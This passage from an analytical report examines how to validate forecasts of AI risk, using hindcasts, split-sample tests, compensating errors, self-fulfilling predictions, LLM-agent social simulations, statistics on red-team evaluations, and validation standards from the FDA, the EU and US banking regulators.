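| Test | Example with yearly cybercrime figures | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fit known data | Build on 2018–2025, compare with 2018–2025 | Whether it can predict anything |
| Predict a held-out period | Build on 2018–2020, compare with 2021 | Whether it works when conditions change |
| Predict a period with different conditions | Build on the years before criminals had useful AI, compare with the years after | Whether it works after a larger change |
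| Forecast forward | Publish a forecast for 2027, compare in 2028 | Whether it will work again |

Hydrologists have thought about these distinctions for decades when testing models that calculate river flow from rainfall and temperature. In a *split-sample test*, they fit a model to data from one period and test it on another. In *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, Klemeš (1986) proposed that the test should be as demanding as the model's intended use. To estimate the flow of an unmeasured river, hydrologists should fit the model to one river and test it on a neighbouring one. To predict flow in a drier climate, they should fit it to wet years and test it on dry ones, which is a *differential split-sample test*. To predict the flow of an unmeasured river in a drier climate, they should test the model on both a different river and drier years than those used to fit it.

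An AI developer could do the same by fitting a relationship between test scores and production rates on releases used mostly for chat, then testing it on releases used mostly with tools. Replaying an AI model on its own past traffic, as OpenAI does, is an easier test because the AI model and the conversations stay the same.

The differential test does not always reveal more than the ordinary one. Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Note*, cite one early comparison in which the two gave similar results and another in which the differential test was better at telling four river models apart. They also describe a cheaper check that needs no second round of fitting. They run a river model over at least 20 years and calculate its relative error for each year:

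relative error = simulated flow / observed flow − 1

They then look for a correlation between the error and that year's temperature, rainfall or humidity. A river model that is right on average may still predict too much water in dry years and too little in wet ones, which is a reason not to use it for a drier climate. On 21 French rivers, this check showed much the same trends as a far more laborious method that refits the river model to one ten-year period after another.

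The same idea could help with forecasts of AI behaviour. Suppose a developer's forecasts for five releases were 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 times the observed rates, while the share of conversations involving tools rose with each release. All five forecasts would pass a test that allowed errors of up to a factor of 2. But the forecasts fell further below the observed rates as tool use rose, so the developer should expect the next one to fail if tool use rises again.

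### The case for the requirement

A risk model depends on assumptions about causes, such as how many attackers there are, how often they try and how often they succeed. If researchers enter the values for a past year and get ten times the recorded harm, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. They then have no reason to trust the same assumptions about next year, however plausible each number looked to the experts who supplied it. Requiring a model to reproduce past outcomes also restrains forecasters who might otherwise adjust their assumptions until the result agrees with what they already believed.

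Climate science has a good forecasting record. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, made between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed, and found that ten were consistent with the observations.

Some of the other projections missed because they assumed the wrong emissions. A temperature projection combines a guess about future emissions with a calculation of how the climate will respond, and climate scientists are responsible only for the calculation. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of *forcing*, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

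The same correction would make tests of risk models fairer. Suppose a risk model assumes 20 criminal groups and forecasts 40 incidents, but only 10 groups form and they cause 20 incidents. The forecast total is twice the actual one, but the estimate of two incidents per group is correct. A reader who saw only the totals might discard that estimate too.

The climate projections also passed a harder test than most hindcasts, because their authors published them before the warming occurred and could not have adjusted them to fit it. But the comparison covers one slowly changing global average, so it is weaker evidence about the models' other outputs, such as local rainfall.

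Jackson and colleagues give flood insurance as another field with the necessary data, since insurers can compare their risk models with records of past floods. Even these records cover ordinary floods better than extreme ones. Fifty years of measurements on one river have only about a 40% chance of including a once-in-a-century flood. Insurers can address this by combining records from many rivers, since fifty years of records from 200 rivers should contain about 100 such floods.

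The main objection is that a failed test doesn't show what failed. The recorded outcome or the past inputs may be wrong. A river model with a sound structure can also fail the differential test because of how its users adjusted it, according to a study that Nicolle and colleagues cite. A supporter of the requirement can reply that forecasters must still account for a failure. They can look for the fault, as Hausfather and colleagues did when they separated emissions from the climate's response, but they can't assume it lies in the data.

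### Why AI risk models have little to reproduce

Jackson and colleagues focus on catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on some cases in which people lose control of an AI system. The catastrophes in these risk models have not happened, and few people have documented the near misses. AI forecasters also have only one world to observe, unlike insurers with their 200 rivers.

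Cybercrime has the best data of these fields, but they have serious gaps. Sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did. A record may show that an attack occurred without showing which tools the attackers used, and the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI helped find or exploit them. A risk model could therefore reproduce the total number of attacks and still be completely wrong about AI's contribution.

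Estimating uplift will get harder as more people use AI. Suppose there are 300 successful attacks in a year when nearly every attacker uses AI. We could not tell from the record whether there would have been 100 or 250 without it, so AI might have added 200 attacks or 50. Jackson and colleagues expect that only studies with recruited participants will be able to answer such questions.

A fair test must also compare the risk model with an outcome of the same scope. SaferAI's nine risk models cover only part of cybercrime, so if they reproduced the total cost of cybercrime, they would be overestimating the part they cover. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants saw many current methods as giving a lower bound on total risk because the methods cover only part of it.

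Nobody can show that a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but the model is meant to help people avoid those outcomes. The workshop did not resolve this dilemma, but Jackson and colleagues describe checks that provide partial validation.

In sensitivity analysis, researchers vary an input and see how much the result changes. In a risk model that multiplies its inputs, halving any input halves the result, so the input with the proportionally widest range adds the most uncertainty. If the number of groups could be anywhere from 1 to 40 and the chance of success from 4% to 8%, the first range can change the result by a factor of 40 and the second only by a factor of 2. Better data on the number of groups would therefore reduce the uncertainty far more than better data on the chance of success.

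Another check uses the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint effect among its causes. Suppose AI raises the number of attackers from 100 to 200 and their chance of success from 10% to 30%, with one attempt each. Successful attacks rise from 10 to 60. If the number of attackers rises first, it adds 10 successful attacks, and the higher chance of success then adds 40. In the other order, the chance of success adds 20 and the number of attackers adds 30. Averaging over both orders attributes 20 of the 50 extra successful attacks to the number of attackers and 30 to the chance of success. Researchers can repeat this with each expert's estimates. If the chance of success has the larger share under every expert's estimates, the ranking is stable.

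The two checks can show where an error would matter most, but neither compares the model's results with observed outcomes. Experts who share the same mistake will produce a very stable ranking, and Jackson and colleagues accept that these properties do not guarantee accuracy.

Trials of single links in a risk model, such as the study of novices in a biology laboratory, provide outside evidence. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the results of such trials with the model's estimates before adding those results to the model. Once researchers replace an estimate with the measured result, the two agree automatically, so comparing them no longer tests the model.

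They also recommend building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Weather forecasters combine several models and give more weight to those that have performed well. Without past outcomes to measure performance, AI forecasters would have to choose the weights by judgement. Agreement between risk models is also weak evidence if their numbers all came from the same few experts and benchmarks. Still, two risk models with different estimates of the total damage may both predict that one safeguard would help more than another, which is enough for some decisions.

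### A right total from wrong causes

Even a good record of past outcomes cannot prove that a forecasting model is correct, because an incorrect model can also reproduce it, for instance when two errors cancel out. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz made this argument about numerical models of the Earth in *Science* in 1994. They concluded that observations can support a model of a natural system but never prove it true.

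Two invented risk models for cyberattacks show why this is a practical problem. Both reproduce last year's 120 incidents exactly:

| | Risk model A | Risk model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.2 | 4 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 30% |
| Incidents last year | 120 | 120 |
| If AI adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success | 360 | 200 |
| If AI doubles the chance of success | 240 | 240 |
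| If police arrest 50 attackers | 114 | 60 |

At most one of the two models can be right about the causes, and we can't tell which from the total. If a new AI model adds 20 percentage points to every attacker's chance of success, A forecasts 240 extra incidents and B only 80. Their forecasts also differ for arrests, which would prevent 6 incidents under A and 60 under B. But the forecasts are identical if AI doubles the chance of success, because doubling one input doubles the total whatever the others are. Errors that cancel out in the total therefore don't affect some forecasts but make others badly wrong.

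Checking more than the total can help. Risk model A implies 1,200 attempts and B implies 400, so a reasonably accurate count of attempts would rule out one of them. If the count is 1,200, a third risk model, with 400 attackers who each make 3 attempts and succeed 10% of the time, would fit both the count and the total. This supports the point that the data never single out one explanation. But A and the third model both forecast 360 incidents if the success rate rises by 20 percentage points, so the choice between them doesn't affect that forecast. Their forecasts for the effect of arrests still differ a little, with 114 incidents under A and 105 under the third model.

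Data from a period with different conditions can serve the same purpose as a second measurement. If police had arrested 50 attackers in some earlier year and incidents had fallen by half, A would have failed a test that B passed. Compensating errors are a good reason to distrust a single matched total and to use harder tests.

### When the future is unlike the record

Klemeš described even complete success in his tests as necessary but not sufficient. One reason, according to Nicolle and colleagues, is that the differential test uses the contrast between past periods as a substitute for future change, which may be much larger than any contrast on record. A river model that performs well for the driest decade of the last century may still fail in a much drier one.

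AI can surpass its past performance within months. In the simulated attack on a company network that Anterola and colleagues use, a forecasting model that always predicted the AI would fail would have passed any test on AI models from before April 2026, including a test on a held-out group of them, but would have been wrong about GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Better tests can reduce this problem. For example, a forecaster could have predicted the number of steps completed, which can change before any attack fully succeeds. But no test can provide evidence about conditions that have never occurred. Most current risk models also describe a single moment, with a fixed kind of attack against a fixed defence. Jackson and colleagues point out that defenders respond and attackers then change their methods, sometimes during a single attack. A hindcast of one year's incidents may give no sign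 of how attackers and defenders will continue to adapt to each other.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, because people act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a medical forecasting model can harm patients in this way while its accuracy appears to improve.

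In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. It forecasts who will survive for six months and treats only those with better prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get the treatment. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who would have benefited most.

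The table uses invented numbers, with 100 patients for each kind of tumour, to show what happens to the accuracy. The last column gives the *AUC*, a common measure of how well a forecast ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died. Ties count as half, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | Deaths | AUC |
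|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets treatment | 60 | 50 | 90 | 0.55 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours get treatment | 60 | 20 | 120 | 0.71 |

Thirty more patients die, and the AUC rises because the forecast of a bad outcome helped cause it. Someone who judged the model by how well it ranked patients after the change would call it a success.

A different measure, *calibration*, would reveal that something had changed. It is the agreement between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies. The original data gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival, but only 20% now survive. Good calibration is not a reliable sign of benefit either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a forecasting model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed outcomes. Either the doctors treat each group of patients as they did before,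 or they have changed the treatment only where it has no effect. The proof covers a deliberately simple case, in which everyone or no one previously received the treatment and the forecast separates patients into two groups.

A forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it. If doctors treat the patients with the highest predicted risk and the treatment works, those patients do better than predicted and the forecasting model looks less accurate. Likewise, an AI developer that forecasts a dangerous failure and fixes it before release will make its own forecast wrong. The developer should therefore record what the forecast assumes, such as "if we release this version unchanged", so that nobody later mistakes a useful warning for an error.

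Retrospective validation partly avoids this problem, because nobody could have acted on a forecasting model that did not yet exist. This is an advantage over checks made after release. But van Amsterdam and colleagues note that high accuracy on past data does not guarantee that using the forecasts will help. They recommend randomly giving the forecasting model to some doctors and not to others, then comparing their patients' outcomes. A company that releases only a few AI models a year has too few to run such a trial across them.

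### Harms that have never happened

The objections so far concern whether reproducing past outcomes is sufficient, but other critics doubt that it is necessary, because some harms have no precedent. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before acting leads governments to neglect unprecedented risks. They write about regulation in general, but their argument applies directly to a rule against using a forecasting model without a successful hindcast.

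One of their examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. They say this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per launch, at 95% confidence. A forecasting model that gave no chance of disaster would have reproduced the record perfectly, but one that gave a 5% chance on every launch would still have given the same record a 63% probability. A hindcast could hardly have distinguished the two models.

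Waiting for a better record can be harmful. Casper and colleagues recall that in 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. They describe similar delays over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, with industries encouraging the doubts in each case. In the ozone case, though, scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted people to look for it. If people had refused to use the forecast because it was untested, they might have collected the evidence to test it much later.

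Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, think instead that it is meaningless to estimate the probability of risks from artificial general intelligence, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions." This is a serious objection to treating such an estimate as a measurement, but a weaker reason to do nothing, since a decision not to act also relies on a belief about the risk.

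An untested forecast gives a decision more support when it would take a larger error to change that decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would prevent a $2 billion disaster. An untested risk model puts the chance of the disaster at 2% a year, so the expected loss is $40 million a year. The safeguard is worth its cost unless the model overstates the chance by more than a factor of four. Someone who wants the model to reproduce past outcomes first can reply that nobody knows whether the error is smaller than that, and that forecasters could justify almost any safeguard by imagining a large enough disaster.

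Casper and colleagues partly accept this reply. They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI systems from rules about how developers work, such as duties to report incidents or monitor an AI model after release. They concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone the first kind. But they think it is a reason to adopt the second kind, because these rules are usually less burdensome and produce the missing evidence. Critics might answer that reporting duties also burden developers and can lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues respond that any stricter rules would come from people persuaded by the new evidence.

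Researchers can test parts of a risk model even when the catastrophe it forecasts has no past record. They cannot compare a forecast of AI-assisted epidemics with past ones, but they can check whether the same model gives a reasonable number of people with laboratory training, or a reasonable success rate for a known procedure. Forecasters have no good reason to ignore these partial records where they exist.

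### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker takes a middle position in *Model Evaluation* (2020), arguing that people should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, which depends on who will use it, how and in what circumstances. A model can be good enough for one job even if it misrepresents much of the world, and high overall accuracy isn't enough if the model lacks the one feature a particular user needs.

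On this view, whether risk model A or B, with their 120 incidents each, has passed depends on what the model is used for. Both are adequate for forecasting next year's incidents if nothing changes, and both might be adequate for deciding whether arrests help at all, since both forecast a fall. But neither is adequate for forecasting the effect of an extra 20 percentage points until someone has counted the attempts.

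Jackson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI. They think that someone setting a safety limit may need a cautious upper estimate of the risk, while someone choosing which safeguard to improve first may only need to know whether each would raise or lower the estimate. The same risk model could therefore be adequate for choosing a safeguard but not for setting a limit.

Parker's position explains why neither side of the dispute over past outcomes is right in every case. If a forecasting model will predict outcomes under conditions like those in the past, a test on a held-out period is close to the real task, and requiring one is reasonable. If it will predict the effect of a new kind of AI model, the same test may have little bearing on the task. Requiring it would then reject some useful forecasting models and, more dangerously, approve others without good evidence that they suit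 the task.

This approach can excuse any failure, because a forecaster whose risk model fails a hindcast can always say that its real purpose was to stimulate discussion. Fixing the purpose and the tolerance for error before the test prevents this, but readers may still use the model for things its makers never intended. For example, a dollar figure that researchers publish as an illustration may reappear in a policy paper as an estimate.

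Anyone who claims that a risk model is good enough to forecast an unprecedented disaster also needs evidence for that claim, and must explain why success on the available tests should carry over to the disaster. Forecasters of AI misuse have no theory of how criminals respond to new tools that is as secure as the physics behind climate models, which holds in any century. A good result on past data therefore supports less extrapolation than it would in climate science.

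### Simulated societies of AI agents

Because attackers and defenders respond to each other, Jackson and colleagues mention simulating them as individual agents. Some researchers now simulate societies this way, with AI models playing the people. These simulations are especially hard to validate. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) points out that a policy simulation usually compares several possible futures, only one of which will occur. If a government simulates two policies and adopts the one that does better in the simulation, it never observes the results of the other. It may be able to confirm the forecast for the policy it adopted, but it can't confirm that the other policy would have done worse.

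In a 2025 review, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg call validation the central challenge for this kind of simulation. They found that many studies relied on whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable. That is a poor test because AI models are very good at writing believable text. A simulated voter can give a convincing reason for changing her mind even if few real voters would change theirs.

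In *SocioVerse2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report more demanding tests of their own simulation system. In one, AI agents imitated the rules of ten classic social simulations, and their results matched the originals almost as closely as repeated runs of the originals matched each other. This shows that AI agents can replace the old rules, but the test compared simulations with other simulations, not with real people.

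Another split-sample test used real Twitter data on three American movements: MeToo, Black Lives Matter and the dispute over abortion rights. For each movement, the researchers adjusted the simulation to one period of about a week and tested it on another. AI models played the 300 most influential and active users, and simple rules governed 700 others. Adding the AI-played users improved the correlation with the observed course of opinion in all 15 comparisons. The best correlations with AI-played users were between 0.61 and 0.76, compared with 0.45 to 0.73 for rules alone.

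Correlation measures whether opinion rose and fell at the right times, not whether its level was right. In a test of individual users, the AI models reproduced the stance of the real MeToo users 96.8% of the time, but their F1 score, which penalises a method for missing the less common stances, was only 0.34 out of 1. If that score is a simple average over the three stances of support, neutrality and opposition, a program that always guessed the most common stance and was right as often as the models would score 0.33. The models' accuracy may therefore be high mainly because nearly everyone in the sample held the same stance.

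Zhang and colleagues' simulation of Chicago shows why it is useful to check several outcomes at once. They began with the city's 2010 census, moved 15% of the simulated households at random, and let the agents choose where to live. They measured segregation with the dissimilarity index, the share of either group that would have to move for both to be evenly spread.

| | Black–White | Hispanic–White | Asian–White |
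|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 census | 0.835 | 0.608 | 0.434 |
| After the random moves | 0.716 | 0.500 | 0.423 |
| After 15 steps | 0.782 | 0.577 | 0.435 |

The simulated city recovered just over half of the lost segregation between Black and White residents and about 70% of that between Hispanic and White residents. A much simpler set of rules came closer on Black–White segregation, with 0.839, so anyone who checked only that figure would have preferred the simpler rules. But those rules produced too much segregation between Asian and White residents.

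Returning to a known pattern is still easier than predicting a new one. The researchers used existing studies of segregation to choose the agents' preferences and limits on moving, and the AI model may have learned about Chicago's neighbourhoods in training. A more convincing test would start from the 2010 census and predict the 2020 one, using an AI model trained only on data from 2010 or earlier.

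In any hindcast that uses an AI model, the model's training data may already include the outcome. Zhang and colleagues also simulated households answering surveys of consumer confidence, and compared the results with the official index over 75 months, from January 2020 to March 2026. The simulation beat 12 statistical methods in the United States, the European Union and Japan. But the whole period falls before the stated knowledge cutoff of the AI model that answered the surveys. The researchers withheld each month's official figure from the simulation, but they could not remove what the model had learned in training about later events, such as the pandemic.

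The simulation also averaged its own result with the previous month's official figure, which can hide large errors. Suppose the index falls from 80 to 70 and the simulated households give 60. Averaging 60 with last month's 80 gives 70, so the forecast is exactly right even though the simulated result was wrong by ten points. The researchers chose how much weight to give the old figure using data from January to June 2024, which is part of the test period. In a separate test, removing the old figure nearly doubled the average error, from 1.36 points to 2.53. Removing the simulated households' personal characteristics raised it further, to 3.48, so the simulation itself also improved the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues also tested three months after the AI model's cutoff, which is the right kind of test, but three months are too few to include many sudden changes.

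A simulation of drug purchasing in China shows that two versions of a model can match past outcomes about equally well and still produce different results. Only the drug companies made strategic decisions in the first version, while the government and hospitals also did so in the second. Both versions picked almost the same winning companies as the historical record, scoring 0.784 and 0.790 out of 1, but the typical benefit to society was 27% higher in the second. The list of past winners cannot show which version would better predict the effects of a new policy.

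Past outcomes are sometimes a bad standard for testing a model. Luo and colleagues argue that historical data on marginalised groups partly reflect discrimination, so a simulation that reproduces the data may make the effects of past policy look like facts about how people behave. They want researchers to compare such simulations with what the communities report, and to treat a disagreement as a failure of the simulation. But community reports can also be wrong or unrepresentative, so it might be better to investigate both when they disagree.

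Supporters of social simulation can reply that many uses do not require an accurate forecast. Luo and colleagues mention simulating the crowd at a large event to find weaknesses in an evacuation plan. If the simulated crowd gets stuck at a narrow gate, the organisers can measure the real gate, so the simulation is useful even if it gets the number of people wrong. But they would need to compare its timings with those of real crowds before they could safely use it to conclude that everyone would get out within ten minutes.

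## Which standards of validation apply, and who applies them

Even if a forecasting model only has to be adequate for its purpose, someone must decide how much evidence each purpose needs. Makers of medical devices face this question when they use a computer simulation to argue that a device is safe. In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a standard procedure for answering it, called V&V 40. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since extended that procedure, and its *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends it to companies seeking approval. Under both, a simulation needs stronger evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm.

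### Matching the evidence to the decision

In a talk with the same title as the guidance, the FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) divides the procedure into nine steps:

1. State the question, which must be about the real world and fairly narrow. "Will this device crack under the heaviest load we expect?" is suitable, but "Is the device safe?" is too broad.
2. State the context of use, meaning what the simulation will contribute to the answer and what other evidence will count.
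3. Assess how likely a wrong decision is to cause harm, and how severe the harm would be.
4. Choose the kinds of evidence to collect, such as checks of the computer code, laboratory tests or results from patients.
5. Set a goal for each kind, in proportion to the risk.
6. Explain in advance why the planned evidence would be enough.
7. Collect it.
8. Judge whether the results support the intended use.
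9. Report on all of this separately from the simulation's own results.

The goals in the fifth step are graded. For a laboratory test, the lowest grade might require one sample of the device, the next grade several samples, and the highest grade enough samples to support a statistical conclusion. A company might accept the lowest grade if an error would only inconvenience a patient, but aim for the highest if an error could be fatal.

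The FDA wants this in writing because, it complained, companies often submitted simulations without a clear reason to believe them. Lenz (2022), a regulatory specialist who reviewed the draft, quotes the complaint.

The procedure still leaves a lot to judgement. The FDA does not specify how much evidence a given risk requires, and a company that misses its goals may argue that the results are adequate anyway. A company may also replace a validation test with other evidence that a simulation reproduces real behaviour, such as a good fit to known data. The guidance covers only simulations built on physics or other known mechanisms, so it would not apply to a statistical forecast of an AI model's behaviour, but an AI developer could follow the same steps.

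### One forecast, three uses

Suppose a developer forecasts that a new AI model will give 20 hateful replies per 100,000. The developer could use this number in three ways, each with its own question and its own costly mistake:

| | Ranking two versions | Setting up monitoring | Approving release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which version will give fewer hateful replies? | How many flagged replies should reviewers expect? | Will the rate stay below 60 per 100,000? |
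| Costly mistake | Releasing the worse version | Too few reviewers, or an alarm that stays silent | Releasing an AI model that exceeds the limit |
| Evidence to aim for | Correct rankings of earlier AI models | Typical size of past errors, in both directions | How often past forecasts were too low, and by how much |

Ranking two versions needs the least evidence, because an error that scales both forecasts equally leaves their order unchanged. If the forecast for the other version is 50 per 100,000, the order is wrong only if one forecast is off by a factor more than 2.5 times the other's.

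For monitoring, an overestimate can be worse than an underestimate. Suppose a developer forecasts 20 hateful replies per 100,000, or 10,000 a week at 50 million replies, and sets an alarm at twice that rate. If the true rate is 50 per 100,000, the alarm goes off in the first week and someone investigates. But if the developer had forecast 60 and the true rate was 20, it would have set the alarm at 120, and the rate could rise fivefold without triggering it.

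Approving a release needs the most evidence, because users may be harmed before anyone discovers the mistake. If the forecast is 20 and the limit is 60, the observed value can be up to three times the forecast without exceeding the limit. Three of OpenAI's 20 registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low by more than a factor of 3. If errors on the next release were similar, the chance of exceeding the limit would be about 15%. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 5%, the developer would need 59 past forecasts, none of them too low by more than a factor of 3. Those forecasts would also have to be independent, and OpenAI's 20 are not, because they came from one simulator.

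The developer can rely less on the forecast instead of improving it. If the developer releases the AI model to 1% of users for the first week and measures the rate of the predicted behaviour before releasing it to more, the forecast only has to be good enough to justify that first week.

### How much a clean test can prove

For one common result, a test in which an AI model gives no harmful replies, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a decision needs. Red-team evaluations are tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour. The calculation compares two possibilities, that the AI model has an unacceptable harm rate p or an acceptable one, here half of p. A clean result on n independent prompts is likelier under the lower rate, and it reduces the odds of the higher rate by this factor:

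[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]^n

The factor the developer needs depends on the cost of a mistake. If releasing an unsafe AI model would be 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, release makes sense only when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, the clean result has to reduce them by a factor of 100. The table shows how many prompts that takes:

| Unacceptable harm rate | Unsafe release 10 times as costly as a delay | Unsafe release 100 times as costly |
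|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 prompts | 915 prompts |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 92,097 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100. These sets are large enough only for the first row of the table. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, a clean result on AdvBench reduces the odds that the AI model has that rate, rather than the lower one, by a factor of about 14. Even one failure in 520 would favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average. But if the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, a clean result changes the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

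A clean result is also a very strict condition for release. If a regulator insisted on one, an AI model that just met the standard, with a failure rate of 0.5%, would have only a 1% chance of passing a 915-prompt test. Allowing a few failures would be fairer, but distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate would then take more prompts.

Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. Suppose a team's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe AI models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign reduces the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The attack success rates that companies usually report don't show which case applies. Kaur also warns against counting every prompt in a campaign as a separate trial, since an expert who adapts each of 100 prompts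 to the previous reply has run only one trial.

Kaur sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from benchmark results. A large enough sample meets only one of them, *statistical sufficiency*. *Distributional validity* requires test prompts that represent what people will ask. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. *Structural generalization* requires that an AI model also refuse a harmful request when it takes another form, such as another language, code or a role-play. If either of these two conditions fails, a larger benchmark gives a more precise result but still does not support conclusions about real use.

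Kaur proposes four reforms:

- Developers should register the harms, sampling plan and decision rule before they test.
- They should state which claim a result supports, with its uncertainty, instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful replies.
- Independent bodies should keep some test prompts secret, so that developers cannot train on them.
- Independent evaluators should judge whether a test's design can support the developer's claim.

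The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun something like the third reform. According to the PYMNTS news report *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the agency will test AI models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process images as well as text.

None of the four reforms would have the developer compare its conclusions with behaviour after release. That comparison would be the most direct check on distributional validity. A developer could adopt all four and still not find out that its tests predicted behaviour in real use poorly.

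### What rules for AI ask for

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose AI models. They also find that newer safety practices often do not fit established risk management. The European Union has the most detailed rules for these models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that could cause large-scale harm.

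Under that chapter, a developer tests the AI model, describes how it could cause harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. After release, the developer monitors the model, for example by collecting reports from users or watching public forums for misuse. The developer could therefore have both the forecast and the evidence to check it, but the measures on estimating risk and on monitoring include no instruction to compare them. The stated purposes of monitoring include checking whether the risk has become unacceptable and whether the developer's report needs an update.

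The difference between monitoring risk and validating a forecast matters when the forecast is wrong but the risk stays acceptable. If a developer forecasts 5 bad replies per 100,000, observes 50 and has a limit of 60, monitoring shows that the AI model is within the limit. Comparing the forecast with the observed rate shows that the forecasting model underestimated the rate by a factor of ten, and that the developer should not rely on it for the next release.

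The chapter comes closest to requiring developers to compare forecasts with outcomes in its rule on safety margins. A developer must leave a margin between the estimated risk and the acceptable level. The European Commission says this margin should account for uncertainty in the assessment, and gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example. A developer can know that accuracy only by checking earlier forecasts. If actual rates were up to three times those forecasts, a limit of 60 per 100,000 would require a forecast of 20 or less. But historical accuracy is only an example, so a developer might justify its margin in another way.

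The chapter also lets developers express a risk in words, such as "moderate", which makes it hard to show later that an estimate was wrong. Other provisions would be easier to check. The developer's report to the EU's AI Office must describe foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. It could do this by naming the rate of a behaviour in production that would make it reconsider. The code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also requires developers to estimate when they will have an AI model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and to give their assumptions. Anyone with access to those estimates could later score them.

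METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template for company safety policies (2025) that draws on the code and includes standards for external validity and reproducibility. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers practices for meeting similar standards. Reproducibility is easier to demonstrate than external validity because another team can repeat the test. A developer needs evidence from outside the test to demonstrate external validity, but might offer only an argument that the test is realistic.

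American guidance concentrates on the tests themselves. NIST sought comments until March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for making benchmark results valid, transparent and reproducible. The draft does not oblige developers to compare forecasts with outcomes. In a related NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical methods that estimate both the difficulty of each question and the performance of each AI model. NIST tried these methods on 22 AI models and three benchmarks and often got more precise estimates of uncertainty, though greater precision is not evidence of external validity.

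In August 2026, NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft about AI evaluation, this time from people who use evaluation reports as well as those who write them. Consulting users is sensible because a buyer or manager may treat a test score as a forecast even if the tester didn't intend it as one. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, covers automated tests but leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. Forecasting is part of interpretation, so an evaluator could follow that document closely and still have no guidance on what a score implies for real use.

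### How banks check their forecasts

Banks rely on forecasting models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to hold against losses. The American guidance on these models gives comparison with outcomes a much larger place than the rules for AI do. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced a well-known version from 2011. It describes validation as three activities:

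- checking whether the design and assumptions make sense;
- *outcomes analysis*, which compares the forecasting model's output with what happened;
- continued monitoring, in case customers, products or markets change.

Outcomes analysis includes backtesting. Suppose a bank forecasts that it will lose more than $10 million on one trading day in 100. In a year of 250 trading days, it should see two or three such days. If it sees ten, the forecast is almost certainly wrong, because if it were correct, a year with ten or more would occur less than once in 1,000 years. The Federal Reserve expects a bank to consider adjusting or rebuilding a forecasting model when its errors keep exceeding limits the bank has set.

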